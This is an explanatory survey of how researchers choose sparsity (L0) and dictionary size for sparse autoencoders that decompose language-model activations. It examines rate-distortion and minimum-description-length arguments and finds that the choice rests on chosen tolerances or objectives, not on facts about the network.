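# Is There a Principled Sparsity Level for Decomposing Neural Representations?

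## What a sparse autoencoder does and which two numbers must be chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to decompose the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites each state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns without labels from millions or billions of examples. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a legal term, so that people can use the directions to read, monitor and alter the larger network. Since 2023 SAEs have been a common tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

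Anyone who trains an SAE must choose how many directions can be active at once and how many the dictionary contains. Different choices produce different dictionaries, and so different accounts of what the network represents. Researchers disagree about whether there is any reason beyond convention to prefer one choice over another.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Activations have 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small model common in early experiments, and several thousand in current open models. In some layers, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), each number is the output of one neuron. The simplest way to interpret the vector would be to find out what each neuron represents.

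This often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts like this is called polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. (A feature is a concept or direction that the network is supposed to represent.) A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. The overlap does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any given input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi,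 Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest case, in which two sparse features share a single dimension. Positive values can represent one feature and negative values the other. When only one is present, the sign shows which, and a decoder that cuts off negative values recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer. The best purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.

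But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular feature directions also produce polysemantic neurons if the directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

SAEs also depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The activation's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the network's behaviour towards the concept. The strong version says that all concepts work this way and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, while the weak version says only that some concepts do. Barez and colleagues find good support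 for the weak version, for instance in experiments that steer a model along a single direction, but list counterexamples to the strong one, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces. An SAE can only represent an activation as a sum of directions, so it effectively assumes something close to the strong version. Any part of the activation that isn't a sum of directions ends up as error or is approximated by a combination of several directions.

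### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries, and let $M$ be the dictionary size. An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the $n$ numbers of the activation into $M$ numbers, usually many more, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each of the $M$ units is a latent. Latent $i$ is active if entry $i$ of $f(x)$ is above zero, and the decoder then adds column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, scaled by that entry, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use the word "latent" only for these learned directions, to distinguish them from the features that the language model is supposed to contain. Much of the dispute is about whether latents match those features.

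In its classic form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

The left-hand term is the distortion, or squared reconstruction error. The function $S$ penalises codes that use many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the distortion. Without the penalty, a dictionary twice as wide as the activation could reconstruct it perfectly by copying the positive and negative parts of every entry, which would teach us nothing. L0 is the average number of active latents per input, and SAE variants differ mainly in how they control it.

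The L1 version uses the sum of the latents' values as its penalty. Counting the active latents would be more direct, but tiny changes to the weights don't change the count, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent can't reduce it. The trainer chooses $\lambda$, and L0 results from training. The L1 penalty also lowers the values of latents that should be active, an effect called shrinkage.

TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removes the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest, so L0 equals $k$ for every token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let L0 vary between inputs. BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ inputs, so $k$ becomes an average. Their SAE on the language model GPT-2 Small used a single latent on some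 inputs and more than 80 on others.

JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold. Entries below the threshold become zero and entries above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is now the number of active latents, with an approximate gradient in place of the missing one. But $\lambda$ still controls L0 only indirectly. To bring JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small near 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues used weights of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008; for the same three targets on Gemma 2 2B they used 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. A value of $\lambda$ evidently has no meaning apart from the network. McDougall and colleagues avoid the search by penalising the squared distance from a chosen target $L_0^\star$:

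$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2.$$

In every version a person chooses the sparsity level, either directly by setting $k$ or $L_0^\star$, or indirectly by adjusting $\lambda$ until L0 looks right. For example, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses whichever $\lambda$, among those tried, gave an average closest to 50 active latents. For part of another robot model, the target was about 80, with a separate $\lambda$ for each layer because a single value gave very different sparsity at different depths.

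SAE versions with the same L0 can also differ in how accurately they reconstruct activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, with the same dictionary size and about 32 active latents each. The ReLU SAE explained 84 percent of the variance in the activations, and the TopK SAE explained 90 percent.

Dictionary size is even more clearly a choice, because the trainer fixes $M$ before training begins and training cannot raise it. Training can lower the effective size, since some latents die, or stop firing altogether. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer and found that larger dictionaries replace a general latent with several more specific ones, which they call feature splitting.

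Gao and colleagues explain why reconstruction error can't settle the choice by itself. A larger dictionary loosens the bottleneck, which makes a lower error easier to reach and comparisons across sizes unfair. In their extreme case, an SAE has infinitely many latents but can use only one at a time. It can then keep a latent for every possible activation and reconstruct all of them perfectly at an L0 of 1, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

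### Values in use

In 2024, a common rule of thumb was 20 to 100 active latents for most models. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, compared this with Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which averaged under 300. The interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom replied that the "true L0" might be very high and warned against copying the statistic without a reason. Around that time, Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4.

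More recent suites are smaller, and many offer several settings. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models. Three works cover Alibaba's Qwen models: *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026).

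| Source | Network | Dictionary size | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, every layer | 16k, 256k | targets of 10, 100 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, four layers per model | 16k to 1m | targets of 10, 50, 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32K to 128K | k of 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, instruction-tuned | 16K, 65K | 80, 160 |
| *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* | Qwen3-4B | 26,624 | k of 192 |

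Within one family of networks, the number of active latents ranges from 50 to 192. The recorded reasons for such choices are mostly practical. Most dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* are 16 times as wide as the activation, and some are 64 times as wide to capture finer detail. The value of 192 comes from a run that used a software library's default settings.

*What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026), a study of networks that store images, chose its settings more carefully. It tried four dictionary sizes against five values of $k$ and settled on 4,096 latents with 32 active, because that combination did well on four diagnostics at once. It chose the dictionary size because larger dictionaries gave latents confined to smaller parts of the image. This evidence supports the choice only for someone who already wants localised latents.

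### A curve without a knee

If the network itself determined a correct L0, it might appear as a bend, or knee, in a plot of error against L0. Error would fall steeply as the SAE gained the latents it needed, then level off once it had them all.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained L1 SAEs on small language models with many penalty weights and plotted the average number of active latents against the share of variance left unexplained. The trade-off was consistently smooth, with no bump or knee. They took this as "some evidence that there is not a single correct way" to decompose activations sparsely, but said that confirming it would need many more experiments.

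A small calculation shows why the caution was right. Suppose that every activation contains exactly $s$ features, in perpendicular directions, and that the SAE has found all of them. If the features are equally strong, each active latent removes the same amount of squared error. With $L$ latents active a fraction $1 - L/s$ remains, and the line runs straight down to a sharp corner at $L = s$. Now let the strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. An SAE that has to economise drops the weakest features. If it drops all those below a threshold $t$, it keeps $L = s(1-t)$ of them and incurs an error of $s t^3/3$, out of a possible $s/3$. The fraction that remains is therefore

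$$t^3 = \left(1 - \frac{L}{s}\right)^3.$$

With $s = 50$, 25 active latents leave an eighth of the error and 40 leave less than one percent. The curve flattens gradually and has no knee at 50, even though 50 is the right answer by construction. The lack of a knee is therefore evidence against features being about equally strong, but much weaker evidence against there being definite features at all.

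Later work at larger scale fits the same description but adds little evidence for it. Gao and colleagues found that a smooth formula in $k$ and dictionary size describes the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, as long as $k$ stays far below the length of the activation. But a smooth formula would not show a small knee in the error curve.

### Three things "principled" could mean

Someone who asks for a principled sparsity level may want any of three things, and an argument that establishes one may not establish the others.

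Facts about the network might determine the sparsity level. On this view, an activation contains a definite number of features, the network has a definite number in total, and a good SAE matches both. Choosing L0 is then a kind of measurement, so people with different purposes should arrive at the same number, and if two suites use different values for the same layer, at least one is wrong. The claim that each SAE has a single correct L0 falls under this meaning, which is the most demanding of the three because features must exist independently of the SAE and also leave some trace that lets a researcher count them, as a knee would have.

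A stated objective and a tolerance might also fix the level. For example, the rule could be to choose the smallest L0 that leaves at most 10 percent of the variance unexplained, for a given type of SAE and a dictionary of 65,000 latents. If the curve of unexplained variance against L0 falls smoothly, this rule has exactly one answer, and it needs no premise about true features. But whoever writes the rule chooses the 10 percent. A tolerance of 5 percent would give a higher L0, and nothing in the curve favours either tolerance. The objective can also be challenged. Bricken and colleagues hoped to rank SAEs by the total information in autoencoder and data, but dropped the idea because the ranking did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. It could favour a code with hundreds of active latents over a much sparser one.

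Finally, the task might determine the level. Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens but, up to a point, improved the recovery of known concepts and gave single latents more contained effects on the model's output. Someone who wants short descriptions of latents therefore has a reason to choose a lower L0 than someone who wants to detect a known concept. Each can defend their choice by testing it on their own task, without claiming that the other is wrong about the network.

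## Sparsity and reconstruction error as a rate-distortion problem

Choosing the smallest L0 that keeps the reconstruction error within a tolerance is a rate-distortion problem. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded as part of information theory, studies how short a message can be when some error is acceptable.

A sender observes a signal $x$, such as a stretch of sound, and transmits a message from which a receiver builds an approximation $\hat{x}$. The rate is the length of the message in bits. The distortion $d(x,\hat{x})$ is a number that grows as the approximation gets worse. Shannon's rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a budget $D$:

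$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})]\,\le\, D} I(x;\hat{x}).$$

The minimum covers every rule for producing $\hat{x}$ from $x$, including rules that involve chance. $I(x;\hat{x})$ is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing $\hat{x}$ reduces uncertainty about $x$. If the signal consists of independent Gaussian numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, and the distortion is squared error, then

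$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} \qquad (D \le \sigma^2).$$

Reducing the error to a quarter of the variance takes 1 bit per number, and reducing it to a sixteenth takes 2 bits. Each additional bit divides the error by four, so the error keeps falling however many bits are used.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, carry this picture over to SAEs. The sender and receiver agree on the SAE's weights in advance. For each activation, the sender runs the encoder and transmits only the sparse code, and the receiver runs the decoder. L0 stands for the rate and mean squared error for the distortion:

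$$R^\star(D_0) = \min_{\theta}\left\{\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(x)\|_0 \;:\; \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}_\theta\|_2^2 \le D_0\right\},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Plotting $R^\star$ against $D_0$ gives the frontier, the curve of the best attainable pairs of L0 and error. If an SAE lies off the frontier, some other SAE has the same error with fewer active latents.

The frontier depends on the chosen class of SAEs as well as on the activations, because it is a minimum over that class, whereas Shannon's is a minimum over all possible codes. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin and Townsend (2026) replaced the encoder's fixed activation function with a trainable ratio of polynomials, which adds only 20 parameters. They then fine-tuned existing SAEs on three language models while holding L0 fixed, and the error fell for every type of SAE they started from. A rule such as "the smallest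 L0 that leaves 10 percent of the variance unexplained" can therefore give a lower number after each improvement in SAE design, even though the language model has not changed.

### Why a frontier does not give a point

The frontier rules out wasteful SAEs but gives no reason to prefer one efficient SAE to another, because moving along the curve always trades sparsity against error. To pick a point, someone has to supply either the budget $D_0$ or an exchange rate between the two quantities. The exchange rate is the $\lambda$ in the training objective, at least when the penalty counts active latents, because minimising $D + \lambda R$ weighs each active latent the same as $\lambda$ units of squared error.

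Take again the 50 features whose strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. An SAE that drops every feature weaker than $t$ has $50(1-t)$ active latents and an error of $50\,t^3/3$. Its total cost is

$$\frac{50\,t^3}{3} + 50\,\lambda\,(1-t),$$

which is lowest at $t = \sqrt{\lambda}$. In other words, the SAE should represent a feature only if its squared strength exceeds the price. A price of 0.25 gives 25 active latents, 0.04 gives 40, and 0.01 gives 45. All of these lie on the frontier, and only a price of zero gives the true number, 50. If all 50 features had a strength of 1 instead, the frontier would have its corner at 50 and every price between 0 and 1 would select it. A sharp corner would thus make the exchange rate nearly irrelevant, which is why the missing knee matters so much here.

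The formulas that researchers have fitted to real SAEs have no such corner. In the one that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 autoencoders, the error that would remain however wide the dictionary became is

$$\exp(-1.32 - 0.085\ln k).$$

Each doubling of $k$ lowers this floor by about 6 percent, whether from 16 to 32 or from 64 to 128, so no value of $k$ stands out in the formula.

The same error tolerance also has different implications in different layers of a network. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted similar surfaces to 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. How much a wider dictionary helped varied from layer to layer, and the geometry of the activations predicted part of that variation. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, they varied the number of local degrees of freedom and the curvature independently. The degrees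 of freedom governed how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, and the curvature governed how much error remained at the largest size. Meeting a single error tolerance throughout a network would therefore require different values of L0 in different layers, and might be impossible in a strongly curved layer at any L0 that people would call sparse.

### The argument in premises

Someone who uses rate-distortion theory to justify a particular L0 needs all of the following:

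1. A sparse code is a message.
2. L0 measures the length of that message.
3. Squared error measures the loss that matters.
4. The tolerance is given.

For a given class of SAEs, the right L0 is therefore the smallest one that keeps the error within the tolerance. The inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

No one actually transmits activations, so the message must stand for something else. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats the message, made up of the code and the decoder, as an explanation of the activation, and argues by Occam's razor that a shorter explanation is better, other things being equal. But a short message need not be intelligible. Codes that approach Shannon's limit generally encode long blocks of signals together, so no piece of the message means anything on its own.

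Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several latents together must be roughly the sum of their individual explanations. Without it, a person would have to consider combinations, and 16,384 latents already form 134 million pairs. The requirement is sensible, but it comes from the limits of human readers and has no counterpart in Shannon's theory. Additivity alone doesn't produce sparsity, since a layer's raw neurons are also additive. Sparse codes look attractive only when explanations must be both additive and short. Mencattini and colleagues go further and treat polysemanticity as a third quantity alongside rate and distortion.

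### What L0 leaves out

Reconstructing an activation requires knowing which latents are active and how strong each one is, but L0 measures only how many are active. Identifying one latent takes 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 and 20 bits in a dictionary of 1,048,576. With 50 active latents, moving from the smaller dictionary to the larger therefore adds at most 6 bits per active latent, or 300 bits per token, while L0 stays at 50. The increase can be smaller if the latents that fire most often get shorter codes. The comparison is realistic because Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs of roughly both sizes with a target L0 of 50.

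Precision also changes the number of bits without changing L0. Sending 50 strengths at 8 bits each takes 200 bits more than sending them at 4 bits each. The bit count excludes the dictionary, because the sender and receiver share it beforehand. For activations of 2,048 numbers, the smaller decoder has about 34 million weights and the larger about 2.1 billion.

Comparing dictionaries by L0 alone favours wide ones, because any reduction in L0 then justifies any increase in width. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that this leads back to the SAE with a latent for every activation and an L0 of 1. Counting bits instead of active latents removes the bias, but it requires deciding how to encode each part of the message.

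If two SAEs have the same dictionary size and precision, message length under a simple code is proportional to L0, so an SAE with 50 active latents has a message half as long as one with 100. L0 can therefore serve as the rate when a researcher has already fixed the dictionary, but it can't help choose the dictionary.

### Which errors matter

Shannon's theory works with any measure of distortion, and the measure is normally chosen to suit the application. The designers of MP3, for example, modelled human hearing so that errors would fall where listeners are unlikely to notice them. For an SAE, the obvious measure is how much the reconstruction error affects the rest of the network.

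Squared error charges the same for an error in any direction of activation space, but the network may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another. For a small error $\delta = \hat{x} - x$, the two measures compare as follows:

$$\text{squared error} = \delta^\top\delta, \qquad \text{change in output} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G(x)\,\delta.$$

The change in output here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's next-token predictions with and without the error. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The matrix $G(x)$ depends on how the predictions respond to small changes in the activation. Zaher and colleagues set out this matrix for a language model and point out that small errors in some directions do not change the output. They did not compute the matrix for their SAEs. They cite earlier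 work in which SAE reconstructions raised a model's loss several times as much as random errors of the same size, so squared error can understate an error's effect on the output as well as overstate it.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction into GPT-2 Small, ran the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and minimised the KL divergence from the original predictions plus an L1 penalty. Another version also penalised squared error at all later layers. The SAEs below are from the middle of the network and raise the loss by similar amounts.

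| Trained to minimise | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Divergence of the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Divergence of the output and error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Someone who tolerates an increase of 0.145 would conclude that this layer needs about 69 active latents, or about 28, depending on how they trained the SAE. Braun and colleagues also found a case in a later layer that explains part of this gap, where squared error rewarded accurate reconstruction of a direction that the network barely used. The activations vary most along this direction. In the squared-error SAE, 593 latents formed a cluster pointing away from it, while only 2 latents of the SAE trained on the output and later layers fell in the same region. Yet replacing each activation's component along the direction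 with one from another input, leaving out the first token, changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variance.

Measuring distortion only at the output still has two serious faults when the aim is to find out what the network computes. The SAEs trained on the output alone reconstructed later layers' activations poorly, which suggests that the network was reaching similar predictions by a different route. Their latents also changed considerably from one random seed to another. Adding the later-layer errors to the training loss largely fixed both problems, but it required choosing another weight, for those errors relative to the output error. Braun and colleagues set this weight to 2.5 for two of the layers they studied and 0.05 for the third.

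*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives a reason not to read too much into the gap in L0. Training SAEs on squared error, then fine-tuning them on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for the final 25 million tokens, reduced their excess loss by 20 to 50 percent. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of that reduction. Much of the excess therefore seems to come from an error that is easy to repair rather than from a dictionary full of the wrong latents. The lower loss also did not reliably make the latents more useful. On SAEBench, a suite of interpretability tests, the fine-tuned ReLU SAEs did better at detecting known concepts with single latents but worse at removing spurious correlations from a classifier. Here too the mixture needed a weight. The raw sizes of the two losses differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending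 on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations, and Karvonen rescaled the KL term in every batch to equal the squared error. This equal weighting is a convenient convention that no fact about the network determines.

A researcher may also care about information that can be read from an activation, whether or not the network uses it. The usual tool is a linear probe, a regression that predicts some property of the input from the activation. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, measures distortion by how much such predictions change. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the activations for $n$ inputs, and $y$ lists the values of the property on those inputs, the best probe with a penalty $\rho$ on large weights predicts

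$$K_X\,y, \qquad K_X = X(X^\top X + n\rho I)^{-1}X^\top.$$

The distortion for that property is $\|K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}\,y\|^2$, with a fresh probe fitted to the reconstructions $\hat{X}$.

Deshpande proves that squared error and L0 together don't determine this quantity. Two inputs are enough to show this. Suppose their activations are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. One SAE reconstructs them as $(1.5,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a second reconstructs them as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$. Both have one active latent per input and a total squared error of 0.25. Because training penalizes large probe weights, stretching a coordinate changes the probe's predictions. The first SAE therefore disturbs a property carried by the first coordinate, and the second SAE disturbs one carried by the second coordinate, so which SAE is better depends on which property someone wants to read.

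Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with this distortion added to the squared error. Across three pairs of SAEs, each with about 32 active latents, the addition lowered the average distortion of probes by 10.6 to 11.4 percent without increasing squared error. The average covers random targets. The new SAE was clearly better on 67 to 69 percent of them, and the ordinary one was clearly better on 9 to 10 percent. With the reconstructions inserted into the frozen network, predictions on ordinary text were slightly closer to the original, but accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a test of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. In a single comparison on Pythia-160M, known concepts were no easier to read from a few latents. So an SAE can improve on one reasonable measure of distortion and get worse on another, with L0 and squared error almost unchanged.

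Averaging over random targets is also a choice of what to protect. In a synthetic experiment, Deshpande designated one family of targets as important, and distortion on that family fell by 25 percent relative to training on squared error. Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, found a similar dependence on purpose when shortening prompts for language models. On synthetic data, where they could calculate the exact limits, a compressor given the question did better than the best possible compressor without it, so the attainable frontier depends on what the compressed signal is for.

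### Whether the network supplies a tolerance

In engineering, the tolerance for reconstruction error often comes from noise in the source. If a microphone adds noise of a known size, there is no point in encoding the recording more accurately than that. Activations have no such noise, because running a language model twice on the same text gives the same numbers, apart from rounding. One could assume that an activation is a sum of features plus noise, but then the tolerance comes from that assumption.

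A bend in the downstream loss might instead set the tolerance for error. When Braun and colleagues calculated how much less their output-trained SAEs raised the loss at equal L0, they left out L0 values below 50, partly because the loss starts to rise dramatically at about that point. This is a practical reason for caution about lower values in that layer, but it is weaker evidence for a natural tolerance. Any curve that falls steeply and then flattens, including a smooth power law, appears to bend somewhere, and the location of the bend depends on the range plotted.

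The most ambitious proposal is that the network has already solved a compression problem of its own. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe one rate-distortion problem nested inside another. In the outer problem, the network's layer is the encoder:

$$R_{\text{net}}(D) = \min_{p(h\mid u)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(y,\,f(h))]\,\le\, D} I(u;h).$$

Here $u$ is the network's input, $h$ the layer's activation, $f$ the rest of the network and $y$ the correct output. The width of the layer limits how much information $h$ can carry. If the task requires more features than the layer has neurons, superposition is the efficient solution. The SAE addresses the inner problem of representing $h$ with the smallest sum of latent values while keeping the squared error within a set limit.

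This is an attractive explanation of why superposition occurs. If we could find the $D$ at which the network operates, we could also use it as the SAE's tolerance instead of choosing one ourselves. But Bereska and colleagues define the outer $D$ as "acceptable task performance degradation", which leaves open who decides what is acceptable. Ordinary training minimises the loss and has no term for mutual information, and people choose the width of the layer. The width sets a definite limit in bits only if the activations have noise or finite precision, since a single exact real number can hold any amount of information.

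Even if the outer $D$ were known, it would not be the right budget for the SAE. It concerns information about the input that the layer has already discarded, whereas the SAE's budget concerns the additional information a researcher discards. For example, GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.139 on the text that Braun and colleagues used, and their SAEs raised it by about 0.145, or 4.6 percent. The original loss measures how well the network predicts text, but it does not determine whether an increase of 0.145 is acceptable.

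Bereska and colleagues also use SAEs to count a layer's effective features. They compute each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation over a dataset and take the exponential of the entropy,

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four latents with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, $F$ is about 1.2. A stable $F$ would be evidence about how many latents a dictionary needs, but not about how many should be active at once. In toy networks that compress 20 features into 5 neurons, $F$ calculated from an SAE had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value from the network's weights.

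To test whether the feature count $F$ depends on dictionary size, Bereska and colleagues trained networks of 64 hidden neurons on a task with a known, limited number of meaningful features, then trained SAEs with dictionaries from half to 16 times the width of the layer. With an L1 weight of 0.1 or 1, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01 it kept rising, and with a weight of 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. The count's stability over a range of penalties is encouraging, but researchers still have to decide which penalties are reasonable before the plateau appears. In this case, knowledge of the task helped to show that the growth at 0.01 was spurious. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using $F$ to compare networks under identical SAE settings, and advise against reading it as the literal number of features in a layer.

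## Description length as a rule for choosing both numbers together

Rate-distortion theory can't choose a dictionary because it doesn't count the bits needed to describe one. The minimum description length principle (MDL) adds those bits to the bits for the codes and the remaining error, and selects the SAE with the smallest total. If the count is sound, this total ranks SAEs that differ in both L0 and dictionary size.

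### Two-part codes

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed MDL in the 1970s for choosing between statistical models of different complexity. In its original form, a two-part code, the sender first describes a model and then uses it to describe the data. The best model minimises

$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data}\mid\text{model}),$$

where $L$ is a length in bits. Suppose that 100 measurements lie close to a straight line. Describing the line takes two numbers, after which the sender transmits each measurement's small deviation from it. A polynomial of degree 99 passes through every point and leaves no deviations, but it has 100 coefficients, so describing it is as much work as listing the measurements. The line wins because small deviations take few bits.

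The number of bits needed to encode an event depends on the probability a model assigns to it. An efficient code uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an event with probability $p$, so an event with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Choosing a code therefore amounts to choosing probabilities.

For an SAE and $N$ activations, the full description has three components:

$$L = L(\text{dictionary}) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[L(\text{code}_i) + L(\text{error}_i)\big].$$

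A larger dictionary costs more to send, but it can shorten the codes or reduce the error.

### From image patches to a "bounce"

Ramírez and Sapiro used this principle to choose both numbers for images in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011), about a decade before researchers trained SAEs on language models. They objected that existing methods left people to tune the sparsity and dictionary size by hand, with no justification except that the results looked good.

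To encode a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, their algorithm starts with no direction active and repeatedly makes whichever change to a single coefficient shortens the description most. It stops when any further change would lengthen the description. The number of active directions thus varies from patch to patch, and no one has to set a penalty weight. One version of the algorithm builds the dictionary by adding directions one at a time, and another starts with a large dictionary and removes the least-used directions. Both stop when the total description length no longer falls. No one has to choose an error tolerance either, because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the sender can transmit the error exactly.

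On a standard photograph of boats, a search that removed directions ended with a dictionary of 170 and a description of 5.13 bits per pixel. Adding directions gave 34 and 5.19 bits, and a faster version of the same search gave 20 and 5.22 bits. The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many directions as the smallest, yet the description lengths differ by less than 2 percent. Some of the spread arises because the searches get stuck at different local optima. Even so, any of these dictionary sizes would be hard to defend as the number of components in the photograph. Ramírez and Sapiro do not try to, since they regard MDL's probability models as tools rather than statements about the true nature of the data.

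A short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) suggested a more ambitious approach, defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", which would determine both what a feature is and how many there are. The researchers measured simplicity by sorting the entries of the codes and the dictionary into a 100-bin histogram. An entry takes few bits if its bin is common, such as the one containing zero, and many if its bin is rare. The sum of the bits over all entries is the "total information".

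They tested the measure on synthetic data, made by randomly projecting sparse vectors with a known number of factors into 32 dimensions. They then learned dictionaries of many sizes with many penalty weights and plotted squared error against total information. Dictionaries whose size equaled the true number of factors had the best combinations of low error and low information, and they also matched the true directions most closely.

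Anthropic added that finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". That inference is reasonable, but the synthetic data favoured a bounce because they had a definite number of factors, combined by addition, with no leftover structure. If real features vary widely in strength and frequency, a bounce could blur in the same way as the knee in the error curve, so failing to find one would be weak evidence against features.

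Later that year, Bricken and colleagues tried total information on a one-layer language model but gave it up because it did not correspond to interpretability. They went back to inspecting latents by hand and monitoring the reconstruction error, the number of latents in use, and how often they fired.

Ayonrinde and colleagues later reported a similar bounce outside synthetic data, though in images of handwritten digits, not in a language model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) still describes the true number of features in a language model as unknown and probably very large. If that number exceeds the size of the largest dictionary tested, the experiment will show no bounce even if one exists.

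### The procedure for SAEs

Ayonrinde and colleagues turn MDL into a procedure with five steps:

1. Set a tolerance for the squared error, or for the rise in the language model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and values of L0 that all meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latents' values as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. For each latent, find how often each rounded value occurs, including zero, and calculate the entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to send that value. Add the entropies of all the latents.
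5. Choose the SAE with the smallest sum.

A simpler formula gives an approximate upper limit on the length of the code for one activation:

$$\text{bits} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 M).$$

Here $M$ is the dictionary size and $B$ is the number of bits used to encode the strength of each active latent. The term $\log_2 M$ is the length, in bits, of the label that identifies a latent. At a fixed error, a wider dictionary usually allows a lower L0 but requires longer labels, so a dictionary of intermediate size may give the shortest code.

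They tested the procedure on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by training SAEs directly on the images with a squared-error tolerance of 0.015. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, or diffuse patterns covering the whole image. Their descriptions were long because they included strengths for so many latents. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 learned latents that resembled entire digits from the dataset, and their long labels also made for long descriptions. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose latents looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

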